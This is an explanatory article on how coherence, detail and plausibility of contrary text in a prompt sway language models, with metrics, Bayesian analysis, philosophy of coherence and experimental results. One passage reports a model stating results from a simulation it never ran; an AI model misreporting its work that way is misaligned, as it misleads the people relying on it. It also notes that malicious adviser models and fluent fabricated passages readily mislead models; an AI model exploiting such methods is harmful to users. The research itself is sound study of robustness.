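# How the coherence, detail and plausibility of contrary evidence sway language models

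## What contrary evidence is and how its pull on a model is measured

Contrary evidence is text in a language model's prompt that supports an answer other than the one the model would give unaided. A large language model learns to continue text by training on an enormous quantity of writing. Training also stores many facts in the model's numerical parameters, so a model can answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France without looking anything up. This stored knowledge, which researchers call parametric memory, contains mistakes and stops changing when training ends. Developers therefore add text to the prompt, and some of it contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. Since 2021, experiments have tested how models respond to such contradictions and how much the response depends on the contrary text's coherence, detail and plausibility.

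### Where the two answers come from

An experiment of this kind usually starts by recording the model's prior answer, the one it gives before seeing any evidence. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models questions without evidence and had each model write a short background passage supporting its answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and works, ChatGPT was right 44.6% of the time, wrong 44.4%, and declined to answer the rest. They kept the wrong answers, since these also come from the model's parameters, and discarded the refusals. They then repeated each question with the model's own passage as evidence, which changed between 2.3% of answers (Llama2-70B) and 16.6% (Vicuna-33B). They discarded these cases too, because a model that drops an answer after reading its own argument for it probably had no firm answer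 to contradict.

Outside text reaches the prompt by several routes, and search is the most familiar. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up documents related to the question and pastes them into the prompt. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that GPT-4o answered 46.7% of about 1,300 factual questions correctly with no document and 94.1% with a correct one. The paper also recalls that Google's AI search summaries advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had fetched satirical or mistaken pages. Tools, such as third-party plug-ins, also return text to the prompt, and whoever controls the tool controls that text. A user can also simply type that the answer is wrong.

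Contrary evidence increasingly comes from other models. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) paired six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, with an adviser model while they picked a second-hand listing, looked for a safe download or chose a code patch. The six solved about 71% of the tasks without advice, 91% with honest advice and 31% with malicious advice.

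When evidence in the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the model can repeat its prior answer, adopt the contrary one, or output something else, such as a third answer or a statement that it cannot tell. The disagreement alone does not show which response is right, because the evidence may be a hoax or may report an election held after training ended. An ideal reader would change its belief only as much as the evidence justified.

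### One false claim in four forms

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and its prior answer is Paris. A contrary claim can be a bare assertion, without reasons or details: "The capital of France is Lyon." It can be made by entity substitution, in which an experimenter changes only one name in a true passage: "Lyon, the capital of France, lies on the Seine and is famous for the Eiffel Tower." Or someone can write a new passage around the claim: "Lyon became the capital of France in 2019, when the National Assembly left Paris for a new building where the Rhône meets the Saône. The ministries followed within two years." The move is invented, but the details are consistent with each other, and the two rivers do meet in Lyon.

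The test material of Xie and colleagues includes an absurd claim written in good prose. At their instruction, ChatGPT wrote a smooth paragraph stating that the capital of the Kingdom of France is Néma, which is a town in Mauritania. The paragraph cites an official government website and places the royal palace, the seat of government, museums and galleries in the town.

Five terms describe how these texts differ. Coherence is how well the statements in a text fit together and support one another. Detail means specifics added to a claim, such as names, figures, dates, mechanisms or citations. Plausibility is how probable the claim is, given everything else the reader knows. Deviation is how far the stated answer is from the correct or known one. Surface persuasiveness is how much a text persuades through features such as fluency, length and a confident tone, which a false text can have as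 easily as a true one.

| Form | Coherence | Detail | Plausibility | Deviation | Surface persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion (Lyon) | Nothing to fit together | None | Very low | Moderate: another large French city | Slight |
| Entity substitution (Lyon) | Poor: the landmarks belong to Paris | Some, all of it about Paris | Very low | Moderate | Some |
| Coherent passage (Lyon) | Good | Plenty | Low, though governments do sometimes move | Moderate | Strong |
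| Absurd claim in good prose (Néma) | Good within itself | Plenty | Next to nothing | Extreme | Strong |

The terms overlap more than the table suggests. The substituted sentence about Lyon is internally consistent, and a reader notices the error only by already knowing that the Seine and the Eiffel Tower are in Paris. So when a model rejects such a sentence, the "incoherence" may be a conflict with the model's own knowledge, which is a matter of plausibility. Xie and colleagues found a similar case with a sentence that named London as the capital of the United States but still mentioned the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C., and they suggested that the surrounding words remained too closely associated with the original name. Models accepted passages written from scratch far more readily.

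A small deviation can also be implausible, and a large one plausible. Most people who remember when the Bastille fell would at once reject a text that dates it to 1788, only one year off, but hardly anyone could tell if a text multiplied the population of an obscure village by ten. Experimenters like deviation because they can control it directly. Wu and colleagues multiplied drug doses and sports records by factors from 0.1 to 10, and they replaced place names in three steps, so that Miami became Fort Lauderdale, then an invented city called Marisole, then "Miameme".

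In the study of human testimony, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* that listeners guard against misinformation partly by judging the speaker and partly by checking what the speaker says against the beliefs that come to mind in understanding it. Someone who believes Gil is a doctor and then hears that he is 22 notices that medical training takes longer than that, and has to give up either the belief about Gil or some trust in the informant. Sperber and colleagues also noted that a speaker who expects this check can get past it by adding statements that cohere with the claim.

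In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, a later reply to a critic, Sperber (2013) argued that speakers are honest largely because hearers check what they are told. This presumably works only if speakers lose something when they are caught, and the writer of an anonymous web page loses little. It also used to take a liar some effort to be coherent, but ChatGPT wrote the Néma paragraph on request.

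### The first experiments

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) built the set-up that later work copied or reacted against in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions paired with passages, kept those whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same kind, drawn at random from the same dataset. For example, one altered passage on the First World War said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought, the model still answered Germany.

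Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a text-generating model from Google, which they trained further to answer questions from a single passage. They scored only questions that it had answered correctly from the unaltered text. A version trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. On questions resembling the training data, larger models went back to the original answer more often. Among responses that gave either the original or the substituted answer, the share giving the original rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that models of this type are unlikely to rely on retrieved text over what they learned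 in training.

Two findings in Longpre and colleagues' own data narrow that conclusion. The share of old answers was 27.1% on development questions whose answers had also appeared in the training set and 1.5% on the rest, so many of the old answers were ones the model had recently seen in training. The swapped passages were also less fluent than the originals, with 84% of a hand-graded sample judged fluent, against 98% of the original passages. In a follow-up, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022), models that read many passages at once gave old answers in only 2–15% of cases when every passage carried the substitution.

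Longpre and colleagues treated the substituted answer as the ideal response because they thought a system that retrieves documents should follow them. They made an exception for nonsensical swaps, such as a date replaced by a person's name, where they accepted that a model may have good reason to doubt the text. When a nonsensical swap replaced a number with a word, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time.

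### Three ways to count

The share just quoted is the memorization ratio, and Longpre and colleagues defined it:

memorization ratio = prior answers ÷ (prior answers + contrary answers)

Suppose a model reads 100 altered passages and gives its prior answer 20 times, the contrary answer 45 times and something else 35 times. The ratio leaves out the 35 other responses, so it is 20 ÷ 65, or 31%. A model that split 4, 9 and 87 would also score 31%, although it rarely gave either answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a model never knew the original answer, a ratio near zero doesn't show how strongly the text influenced it.

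The context preference rate, which Wu and colleagues use, keeps every response in the denominator:

context preference rate = contrary answers ÷ all responses

The two models above now score 45% and 9%. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On questions where only the prior answer was right, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and kept its own 32.7%, while Llama-3 adopted the document's 52.9% and kept its own 20.8%. Context preference makes Llama-3 look harder to sway, but memorization ratio makes it look easier, at 28% against GPT-4o's 35%, because more than a quarter of Llama-3's responses matched neither answer.

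Neither number depends on whether the model's prior answer or the evidence was correct, so interpreting them requires knowing what the test contained. If all the evidence in a test is false, a model that ignores evidence will get the best score. Wu and colleagues therefore included cases with a correct document and a wrong prior answer. When following the passage counts as success, as it mostly did in 2021, a program that copies whatever it reads gets the best score.

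Selectivity combines the two kinds of case:

selectivity = share of right evidence accepted − share of wrong evidence accepted

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user then suggests a wrong answer to each of those 80, and the model accepts it on 20, or 25%. The user suggests the right answer to the other 20, and the model accepts it on 14, or 70%. Selectivity is the difference between these rates, 45 percentage points. It is zero for a model that never changes its answer and for one that always accepts the suggestion.

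Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, computed selectivity for ten models, mostly older or small ones, with a formula they credit to the benchmark SycoBench-600. They count any departure from a right answer as giving way. GPT-4o-mini abandoned right answers after a wrong suggestion 3.9% of the time, the lowest rate of the ten, so a test with false suggestions alone would have ranked it first. But it accepted only 31.6% of correct suggestions, so its selectivity, the difference between the two rates, was 27.7 points, which ranked seventh. Claude 3.5 Haiku abandoned right answers 47.6% of the time but still scored 52.2 points because it accepted nearly every correction. SmolLM3-3B followed every suggestion, right or wrong, and scored zero. Gemma3-4B scored minus 14.1 because it abandoned right answers more often than it accepted corrections.

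Selectivity weighs the two kinds of error equally, which suits few real situations. Someone whose documents are nearly all sound would do better with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and someone under steady attack with GPT-4o-mini. It also shifts when a model merely becomes more compliant. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, deal with this by borrowing from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer says yes. They convert both acceptance rates into positions on a bell curve and subtract:

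d′ = z(share of right evidence accepted) − z(share of wrong evidence accepted)

z is the number of standard deviations from the centre of the curve to the point below which a given share of it lies. Rates of 70% and 25% give 0.52 and −0.67, so d′ is about 1.2. Rates of 95% and 67% also give about 1.2. On this account of the decision, the second model separates right from wrong about equally well, though it gives way far more often and its selectivity is 28 points instead of 45.

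Neither selectivity nor d′ proves that a model recognised a good correction. Correct suggestions come only on questions the model first got wrong, where its answers may have been less stable and easier to change, whatever the user said. Basta and colleagues therefore keep only questions that a model answers the same way several times, and add a control in which the user offers no answer and just asks the model to check its work.

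## What a reader who tracked the truth would do

Selectivity and d′ rank models, but neither gives the score that a perfect reader would get. Even a perfect reader would score below the maximum, because a misprint in a good reference book looks exactly like a correction. The usual standard for such a reader is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that determines how far evidence should change a belief.

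### A dose of 30, 45 or 300 mg

With two rival answers, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of the contrary answer divided by the probability of the prior answer. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding this text if the contrary answer is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the prior answer is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

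Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that the maximum daily dose of a drug is 30 mg, 0.05 that it is 45 mg and 0.0001 that it is 300 mg, with the rest spread over other figures. It then reads a page from a source that prints the right figure 90% of the time. When the right figure is 30, the source misprints it as 45 with probability 0.02 and as 300, by adding a zero, with probability 0.005.

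| Figure on the page | Odds against 30 mg before | Likelihood ratio | Odds against 30 mg after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mg | 0.05 ÷ 0.90 = 0.056 | 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 300 mg | 0.0001 ÷ 0.90 = 0.00011 | 0.90 ÷ 0.005 = 180 | 0.02 to 1 |

The reader should switch to 45 mg after the first page and stay with 30 mg after the second. The second page, which gives 300 mg, is the stronger evidence because this source seldom adds a zero. It is still not enough to change the reader's answer, because the reader started with odds of 9,000 to 1 in favour of 30 mg.

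So a sound reader rejects wild claims more often than mild ones, and false figures close to the true one fool it more often. When the odds favor 45 mg by 2.5 to 1, switching to that figure is a mistake in two cases out of seven. If an experimenter shows this reader only misprints, on drugs whose limit really is 30 mg, it will accept every 45 and reject every 300. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they multiplied drug doses, with models adopting the altered figure less often the further it was from their own. Sound reading would produce that pattern, but so would a crude rule such as "ignore any figure more than twice your own".

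In this example the final odds for 45 mg are 0.05 divided by the misprint rate, so the reader should switch only if the source prints 45 in place of 30 less than 5% of the time. Someone trying to deceive the reader would choose 45 rather than 300, and on a page that anyone can edit the rate may be far above 5%.

Bayes' rule also limits how much a reader should change their belief, so a model can err by over-reacting to evidence, as some do when an adviser disagrees with their answer. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), measures this by prompting a model for its prior belief in a claim, the probability of some evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and its belief after seeing the evidence. It then compares the final belief with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's other answers. A model could pass this test and still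 be badly wrong about the world, for example if it treated every web page as infallible and believed each one.

Stated probabilities also need careful handling. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of logically related events. When the questions were asked in separate chats, the answers contradicted one another more than half of the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Contradictions were much less common within a single chat. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, contradicted itself there in only one of 30 scenarios.

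The same researchers tested updating in a setting much like the dose example. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and made-up terminology, so that knowledge from training couldn't help. Each prompt gave the starting probability of every class, a full statistical description of the available measurements and the results so far, and asked for new probabilities. Models that answered without working were far off after a few results. The newer ones often picked the right class but gave it a probability that was much too high or too low. With reasoning switched on, which lets a model write out its working first, three recent open models came close to the exact answer.

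A harder version had no exact formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, identified the need for a simulation but reported results from one it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, its answers came close to the correct probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) likewise found that larger and more capable models, tested before any training as assistants, update more consistently with the theorem.

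Models well short of the current best can therefore do the arithmetic, but in the protein test the prompt gave them everything they needed for it. A reader of a web page has to estimate how likely someone would have been to write it if it were false, and detail and coherence are two of the few clues available.

### When detail is evidence

A detail supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the page with 45 mg adds that the regulator raised the limit after a trial in four hospitals. If half of correct pages and a fifth of incorrect pages mention a trial, the detail has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raises the odds that the claim is true from 2.5:1 to 6.25:1. If correct and incorrect pages mention trials equally often, the detail adds nothing, however vivid it is. If the incorrect pages come from a language model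 told to be convincing, perhaps 90% will mention a trial. The detail then counts against the claim, because the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.9 and the odds fall from 2.5:1 to about 1.4:1.

A reader who tracked the truth would weigh a detail by how hard it would be for a liar to supply. If a page cites a regulator's notice by number and the reader finds that notice in the official register, a liar would have had to forge the register too. True background facts are much easier to supply. Someone inventing a move of the French capital to Lyon could look up which rivers meet there. A false background detail is more informative than a true one, since a writer who gets the rivers wrong has probably been careless about the rest.

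Adding a detail to a claim can lower the probability of the whole story but never raise it, because the story is true only if both the claim and the detail are true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people regularly judge the more detailed story to be more probable, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example is Linda, a fictitious 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", but almost nobody did when the description gave only her age and sex.

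Adding a cause has the same effect as adding a fitting trait. In April 1982, half of a group of 245 students estimated the chance that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. Professional forecasters did no better. They put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations at 0.14%, and the chance that this would happen and Russia would also invade Poland at 0.47%.

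Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people had taken "probable" to mean something like "a good description" by offering students a bet that did not use the word. A die with four green and two red faces would be rolled 20 times, and a student who picked a sequence that came up would win $25. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with a green in front. The shorter one appears whenever the longer one does, yet 65% of the students playing for real money chose the longer one, whose proportion of green is closer to the die's. The error can be reduced, though. In a question about heart attacks and age, it fell from 65% to 25% when students estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages.

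According to Tversky and Kahneman, a cause or motive raises the judged probability of an event most when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself and does not come to mind unprompted. Contrary evidence that supplies such a cause or motive would probably be persuasive. They also pointed out that an attorney who fills gaps in a case with guesses may make it more coherent, but can only make it less probable.

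This does not contradict the dose example. Mentioning a trial in four hospitals makes it less likely that everything on the page is right, since the trial may have been in three. It can still make the 45 mg limit more likely to be right, if writers who have the limit right mention trials more often than writers who have it wrong. The mistake is to think the story is more probable than the claim it contains because the story explains the claim.

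### Several witnesses and a single author

How much weight coherence deserves depends on how the pieces came to agree. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it highly probable, because false witnesses would be unlikely to hit on the same one. In the dose example, one page giving 300 mg left the odds in favour of that figure at 0.02 to 1. A second page from an equally good and independent source multiplies them by 180 again, to 3.6 to 1, so the reader should now accept a figure it first thought almost impossible. If the second page copied the first, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 0.02 to 1.

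Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, work through a murder case in which one witness reports a butler's jacket, another a kitchen knife, and a third an affair between the butler and the victim's wife. The reports fit together, but this counts for little if the witnesses have conferred, or if two of them saw only the jacket and inferred the rest. The witnesses must be independent, meaning that each reports a fact from observing that fact alone, and they must be partly reliable. If they always told the truth, coherence would add nothing, and if they answered at random, any agreement would be luck.

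Lewis thought each witness needed some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour, who later defended coherence as a source of justification, thought enough independent agreement could justify belief without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* recounts that Erik Olsson proved Lewis right in 2002, if independence has its usual meaning in probability theory. A witness whose testimony alone provides no evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the combined ratio for any number of such independent witnesses is also 1.

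The sentences of a single passage are not independent evidence, because authors who invent one detail can invent others to match it. They could also write equally coherent passages that name Lyon, Marseille or Lille as the capital of France. Philosophers raise the same objection to theories on which coherence alone justifies belief, because any coherent system of beliefs could be contradicted by others that are just as coherent.

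A reader should still trust a text slightly more for being coherent and much less for being incoherent. Suppose 99% of true pages are coherent and 90% of false ones are. Finding a page coherent then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which raises the odds that it is true by only 10%, while finding it incoherent has a ratio of 0.1, which cuts them by 90%.

### What the theorems on coherence prove

Philosophers have asked more generally whether more coherent reports are more likely to be true when the witnesses are independent and partly reliable, which would be the most favourable case for coherence. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that they are not, with reasoning that resembles the conjunction rule. Adding a statement can make a set more coherent while making it less likely that every statement in it is true. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly until someone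 adds "Tweety is a penguin", but the three statements are less likely to be jointly true than the first two. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this comparison leaves out the reports. The three statements, given a report of each, can be more probable than the first two given only their own reports.

The later results take account of the reports and are still negative. They cover any coherence measure that depends only on the probabilities of what the witnesses report. One such measure is overlap, the probability that two statements are both true divided by the probability that at least one is. Another compares the probability that both are true with what it would be if they were unrelated. The results concern whether such measures are truth-conducive, meaning that a higher value always indicates that the reported set is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

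Bovens and Hartmann use three statements from three witnesses. Let *a*₀ be the probability beforehand that none of the statements is false, *a*₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. Let *x* be a witness's rate of reporting a false statement divided by the rate of reporting a true one. Then:

probability that all three are true, given the reports = *a*₀ ÷ (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³)

Two hypothetical stories illustrate the consequences. Each has a 10% prior probability of being entirely true, and the witnesses are equally reliable in both.

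| Story | Chance beforehand of 3, 2, 1 or 0 true statements | All true, with good witnesses (*x* = 0.1) | All true, with poor witnesses (*x* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10%, 0%, 90%, 0% | 92% | 31% |
| Second | 10%, 20%, 0%, 70% | 83% | 35% |

The first story is more likely to be true when the witnesses are reliable, and the second when they are less so. A coherence measure doesn't depend on how reliable the witnesses are, so it ranks the stories the same way in both cases and is wrong in one. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that some pairs of stories can't be ranked by coherence. They call one story more coherent than another only when, at every level of reliability, it gives a larger share of the greatest possible boost to confidence.

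Olsson's theorem of 2005 needs only two witnesses who report the same thing, but it lets the reader's trust in them change when they agree. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of knowing who committed a crime and otherwise names a suspect at random. If there are two suspects and both witnesses name John, he is guilty with probability 60%. With ten suspects this falls to 33%, because he was less likely to be the culprit before they spoke. With 1,000 suspects it rises to 93%, because two guessers would almost never pick the same name. A measure that rates agreement as more coherent when there are more suspects wrongly ranks the case with ten above the case with two, and one that rates it as less coherent wrongly ranks the case with ten above the case with 1,000. Overlap gives all three cases the same value, so it cannot distinguish them. Olsson proved that no coherence measure can both distinguish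 such cases and be truth-conducive.

The proofs assume that the witnesses are independent, that each has some credibility, that coherence depends only on the content of the reports, and that "other things being equal" holds certain quantities fixed. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* sets out the last assumption, which requires the witnesses to be equally reliable in the two cases and the contents of their reports to be equally probable beforehand. Olsson's version of the theorem doesn't require the contents to be equally probable, which is why the number of suspects can change in the example.

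Some critics reject an assumption. Michael Huemer thinks the usual formula for independence doesn't capture the ordinary idea of it, and he questions whether coherence depends on content alone. Others would hold more things fixed when comparing two sets of reports. Olsson, a party to the dispute, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this is perhaps the least troublesome way out, but he warns that holding enough things fixed would make coherence truth-conducive by definition.

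Other philosophers accept the theorems but argue that coherence is still useful. Angere's *Coherence as a heuristic* (2008) treats it as a rule of thumb. In his computer simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability under nearly all the established measures. This seems right for practical purposes, since the theorems only show that the link sometimes fails. But it applies to reports from independent witnesses, which a language model doesn't have when it reads one fluent passage. It may not have them even when it retrieves ten pages, because all ten may be based on the same press release.

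### Tests that tell the two kinds of reader apart

A sound reader would give way to a coherent, detailed passage more often than to a bare assertion, at least up to a point, because true pages usually contain more detail than false one-liners. This behavior therefore does not show which kind of reader a model is. The following comparisons are more informative because they change one thing at a time.

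- Lengthen a contrary claim with text that gives no further reason to believe it, such as restatements, general background or confident phrasing. A reader who tracks the truth should hardly move, while one swayed by surface persuasiveness will give way more often. A small change is defensible if longer pages are on the whole more accurate.

- Attach details that the model can check against its own knowledge, and make them true in one version and false in the other. The passage about Lyon could place the city where the Rhône meets the Saône, or where the Loire meets the Rhine. A reader who tracks the truth will trust the second version less. The experimenter first has to ask about the rivers without the passage, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't notice the error.

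- Present the same claim on several pages, once as copies of a single report and once as separate observations. Only the separate observations should add much to its odds. A reader who counts pages will respond equally to both.

- Have one writer produce right and wrong evidence in the same style, at the same length and with the same number of details. Selectivity should then be clearly above zero for a reader who tracks the truth and close to zero for one who responds only to polish. It will not reach 100 points for anyone, because some false claims are as plausible as the 45 mg misprint.

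## Experiments that rewrite the contrary evidence

Few experiments on contrary evidence change one thing at a time. Most compare a clumsy text with a good one, which tends to be longer, more detailed and more coherent. Xie and colleagues set this pattern in 2023, when they had a model write contrary passages from scratch instead of editing true ones. Other researchers have since repeated the comparison on newer models, and some have tried to find out which feature of the better text sways the models.

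### Writing a passage for the other answer

Xie and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old: ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM2, Qwen-7B, Llama2 (7 and 70 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 and 33 billion). They took their questions from PopQA and from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps to answer, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar.

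After a model gave its prior answer and a passage supporting it, Xie and colleagues chose a contrary answer. On PopQA, they used the correct answer if the model had been wrong, and another name of the same kind if it had been right. On StrategyQA, they changed yes to no or no to yes. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting the contrary answer, and was allowed to make things up as long as the result was realistic. For example, Vivaldi composed the opera *Orlando finto pazzo*, and the contrary answer was Yasunori Mitsuda, who writes music for video games. In ChatGPT's passage, Mitsuda tells an interviewer how the director approached him, studies Italian opera for several months, and sees the opera premiere at La Scala in 2019.

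Next, a program that judges whether one text implies another checked that each passage supported its answer. It was right on 99% of 200 examples that the researchers labelled by hand. After this filter and the one that removed loosely held answers, 9,544 of 14,267 PopQA questions remained for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. Each model then read the evidence and picked its prior answer, the contrary answer or "Uncertain" from a list, because a free-text reply might have mentioned both answers.

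Many of the contrary passages were corrections, including roughly half of those that ChatGPT faced on PopQA before filtering. One correctly told ChatGPT that Otto Preminger produced the film *The Cardinal*. The published memorization ratios pool corrections with fabrications, so readers can't calculate selectivity from them.

### Contrary passages alone, and one on each side

For comparison, Xie and colleagues also swapped names in the models' own passages, using the method of Longpre and colleagues. The models mostly kept their prior answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2, although they were instructed to answer from the text. Llama2-70B and Vicuna-33B kept theirs more often than the 7-billion-parameter versions. Xie and colleagues suppose that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent sentences. Larger models also know more, so the text may have contradicted more of what they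 knew.

The result reversed with the generated passages. Given two contrary passages on a PopQA question and none supporting its prior answer, GPT-4 had a memorization ratio of 8.9%. ChatGPT's was 3.7%, and PaLM2's was the highest of the eight models at 15.8%. The ratios were low even though the prompt invited the models to use their own knowledge. They were mostly a little higher on StrategyQA, where Vicuna-7B kept its prior answer in 44.9% of cases.

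Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model had kept its original answer, and they traced 34 of them to the test material. Some questions were ambiguous. One passage called the horror film *The Fly* a romance, which conflicts with "science fiction horror", but the film does have a love story, and the passage emphasised it. Other questions contained the answer, such as the one about which sport "EuroBasket 1953" belongs to. For the contrary passage, ChatGPT had to invent a cycling race on the day of the basketball final. In a third group, the evidence contradicted common sense. One passage argued that snow is black after explaining that ice crystals reflect all colours equally and so look white.

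Xie and colleagues conclude from these cases that real stubbornness is rare. The snow case should be read differently, because a reader who tracked the truth would also reject that passage. It suggests that plausibility still had some effect on these models, at least when a passage was extremely implausible, though the Néma passage shows that the ordinary test material also included well-written absurdities.

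When the models saw one passage supporting their prior answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4's ratio on PopQA rose from 8.9% to 65.4%, and ChatGPT's from 3.7% to 43.0%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That label is too harsh if the two passages are equally good, because their likelihood ratios then cancel, the prior odds are unchanged, and a sound reader keeps its prior answer every time. GPT-4 also kept its answer more often on questions about popular subjects, which it presumably knew best, reaching about 80% for the most popular. ChatGPT's 43.0% is harder to justify, unless the contrary passages were generally stronger than the ones it wrote for itself. They may have been, because many of them were true and the rest came from a prompt that encouraged invention.

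Sensitivity to the order of the passages is a clearer fault, since the order carries no information about the answer. Llama2-7B kept its prior answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the contrary passage came first, so it mostly followed the last passage. PaLM2 did too. ChatGPT slightly favoured the first passage, and the order hardly affected GPT-4.

In a further test, Xie and colleagues cut one of the two passages down to a bare answer. ChatGPT chose the contrary answer 56.7% of the time when the contrary passage was whole and 18.8% when only its answer remained. Cutting down the supporting passage made almost no difference: ChatGPT gave its prior answer 42.7% of the time before and 43.9% after. This difference is reasonable, because a model that already knows the grounds for its own answer learns nothing by reading them again. The fall from 56.7%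 to 18.8% measures how much a passage adds to a bare assertion, but not whether the gain came from the passage's details, its coherence or just its length.

### One false sentence or a whole paragraph

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, make a simpler comparison between a false answer stated in a single sentence and the same answer elaborated in a fluent paragraph, often with invented evidence. Their dataset, which later researchers call ParaConflict, covers six kinds of fact: capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies' founders and headquarters. Every contrary answer is false, so the share of correct answers measures how well a model resists the text.

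| Model | No contrary text | False sentence | False sentence, told to rely on memory | False paragraph | False paragraph, told to rely on memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 78.1% | 11.3% | 29.6% | 0.2% | 10.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 82.5% | 25.9% | 55.0% | 0.2% | 19.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 78.7% | 11.0% | 70.1% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

Telling Llama3 to answer from memory restored most of its memorised answers when the contrary evidence was a false sentence, but almost none when it was a paragraph. All three models are base models, trained only to continue text and not further trained as assistants, so the instruction's weak effect may be partly because they follow instructions poorly. Some components inside the model also favour the supplied answer after a sentence but the memorised answer after a paragraph.

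Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, the Pythia research models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3, with the last two tested both as base models and after further training. Each model answered 2,146 ParaConflict questions after a false sentence and again after a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the words and word pieces in which models read text. The passage raised every model's context preference rate, by between 1 and 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. The smallest gains were in two versions of GPT-2 that already followed the sentence more than 90% of the time and had little room to rise.

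The passage had the largest effect on the models that had most often resisted the single sentence. Among the Qwen3 base models, the smallest adopted the false answer from a sentence 89% of the time, while the two largest, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, did so only about 40% of the time. After the passage, all five adopted it 95% to 97% of the time. Greater size helped these models resist a one-sentence falsehood but not an elaborated one.

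This may explain why studies disagree about the effect of model size. In most of the families that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, larger models kept the memorised answer more often after a false sentence, as larger versions of T5 had in 2021. But according to the summary in *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), ConflictBank, a dataset that Su and colleagues published in 2024, found larger models more susceptible to conflicts than smaller ones of the same family. ConflictBank gave models claims with evidence attached as well as claims alone. If larger models resist only bare claims, that resistance would not help them against the evidence.

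ConflictBank also sorts contrary evidence by type. In Triedman and Shmatikov's summary, models are more sensitive to conflicts over time or meaning than to plain misinformation, and conflicts that seem reasonable and lie close to what a model knows confuse it more than outright factual errors. A sound reader would have the same difficulty because plausible errors are harder to spot, which is why 45 mg was a more dangerous misprint than 300 mg.

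In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, training a base model into an assistant had no consistent effect. After a false sentence, the Qwen3 assistants gave the memorised answer less often than their base models, by 12.7 points on average, while the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 gave it 20.9 points more often than theirs. These Instruct versions also resisted the coherent passage best, but they still adopted its answer 71% to 76% of the time. The tests included only false passages, so it is unknown whether these versions would also resist a true one.

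### Length, repetition and wording

A 120-token paragraph differs from a sentence in length as well as coherence, so Fouilhé and colleagues tested the effect of length by itself. They kept the one-sentence claim and inserted 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between it and the question. The inserted prose doesn't mention any country, so it gives no reason to believe the claim. Pythia 2.8B adopted the false capital 29% of the time without the insertion and 93% of the time with it, which matches the rate for a coherent passage.

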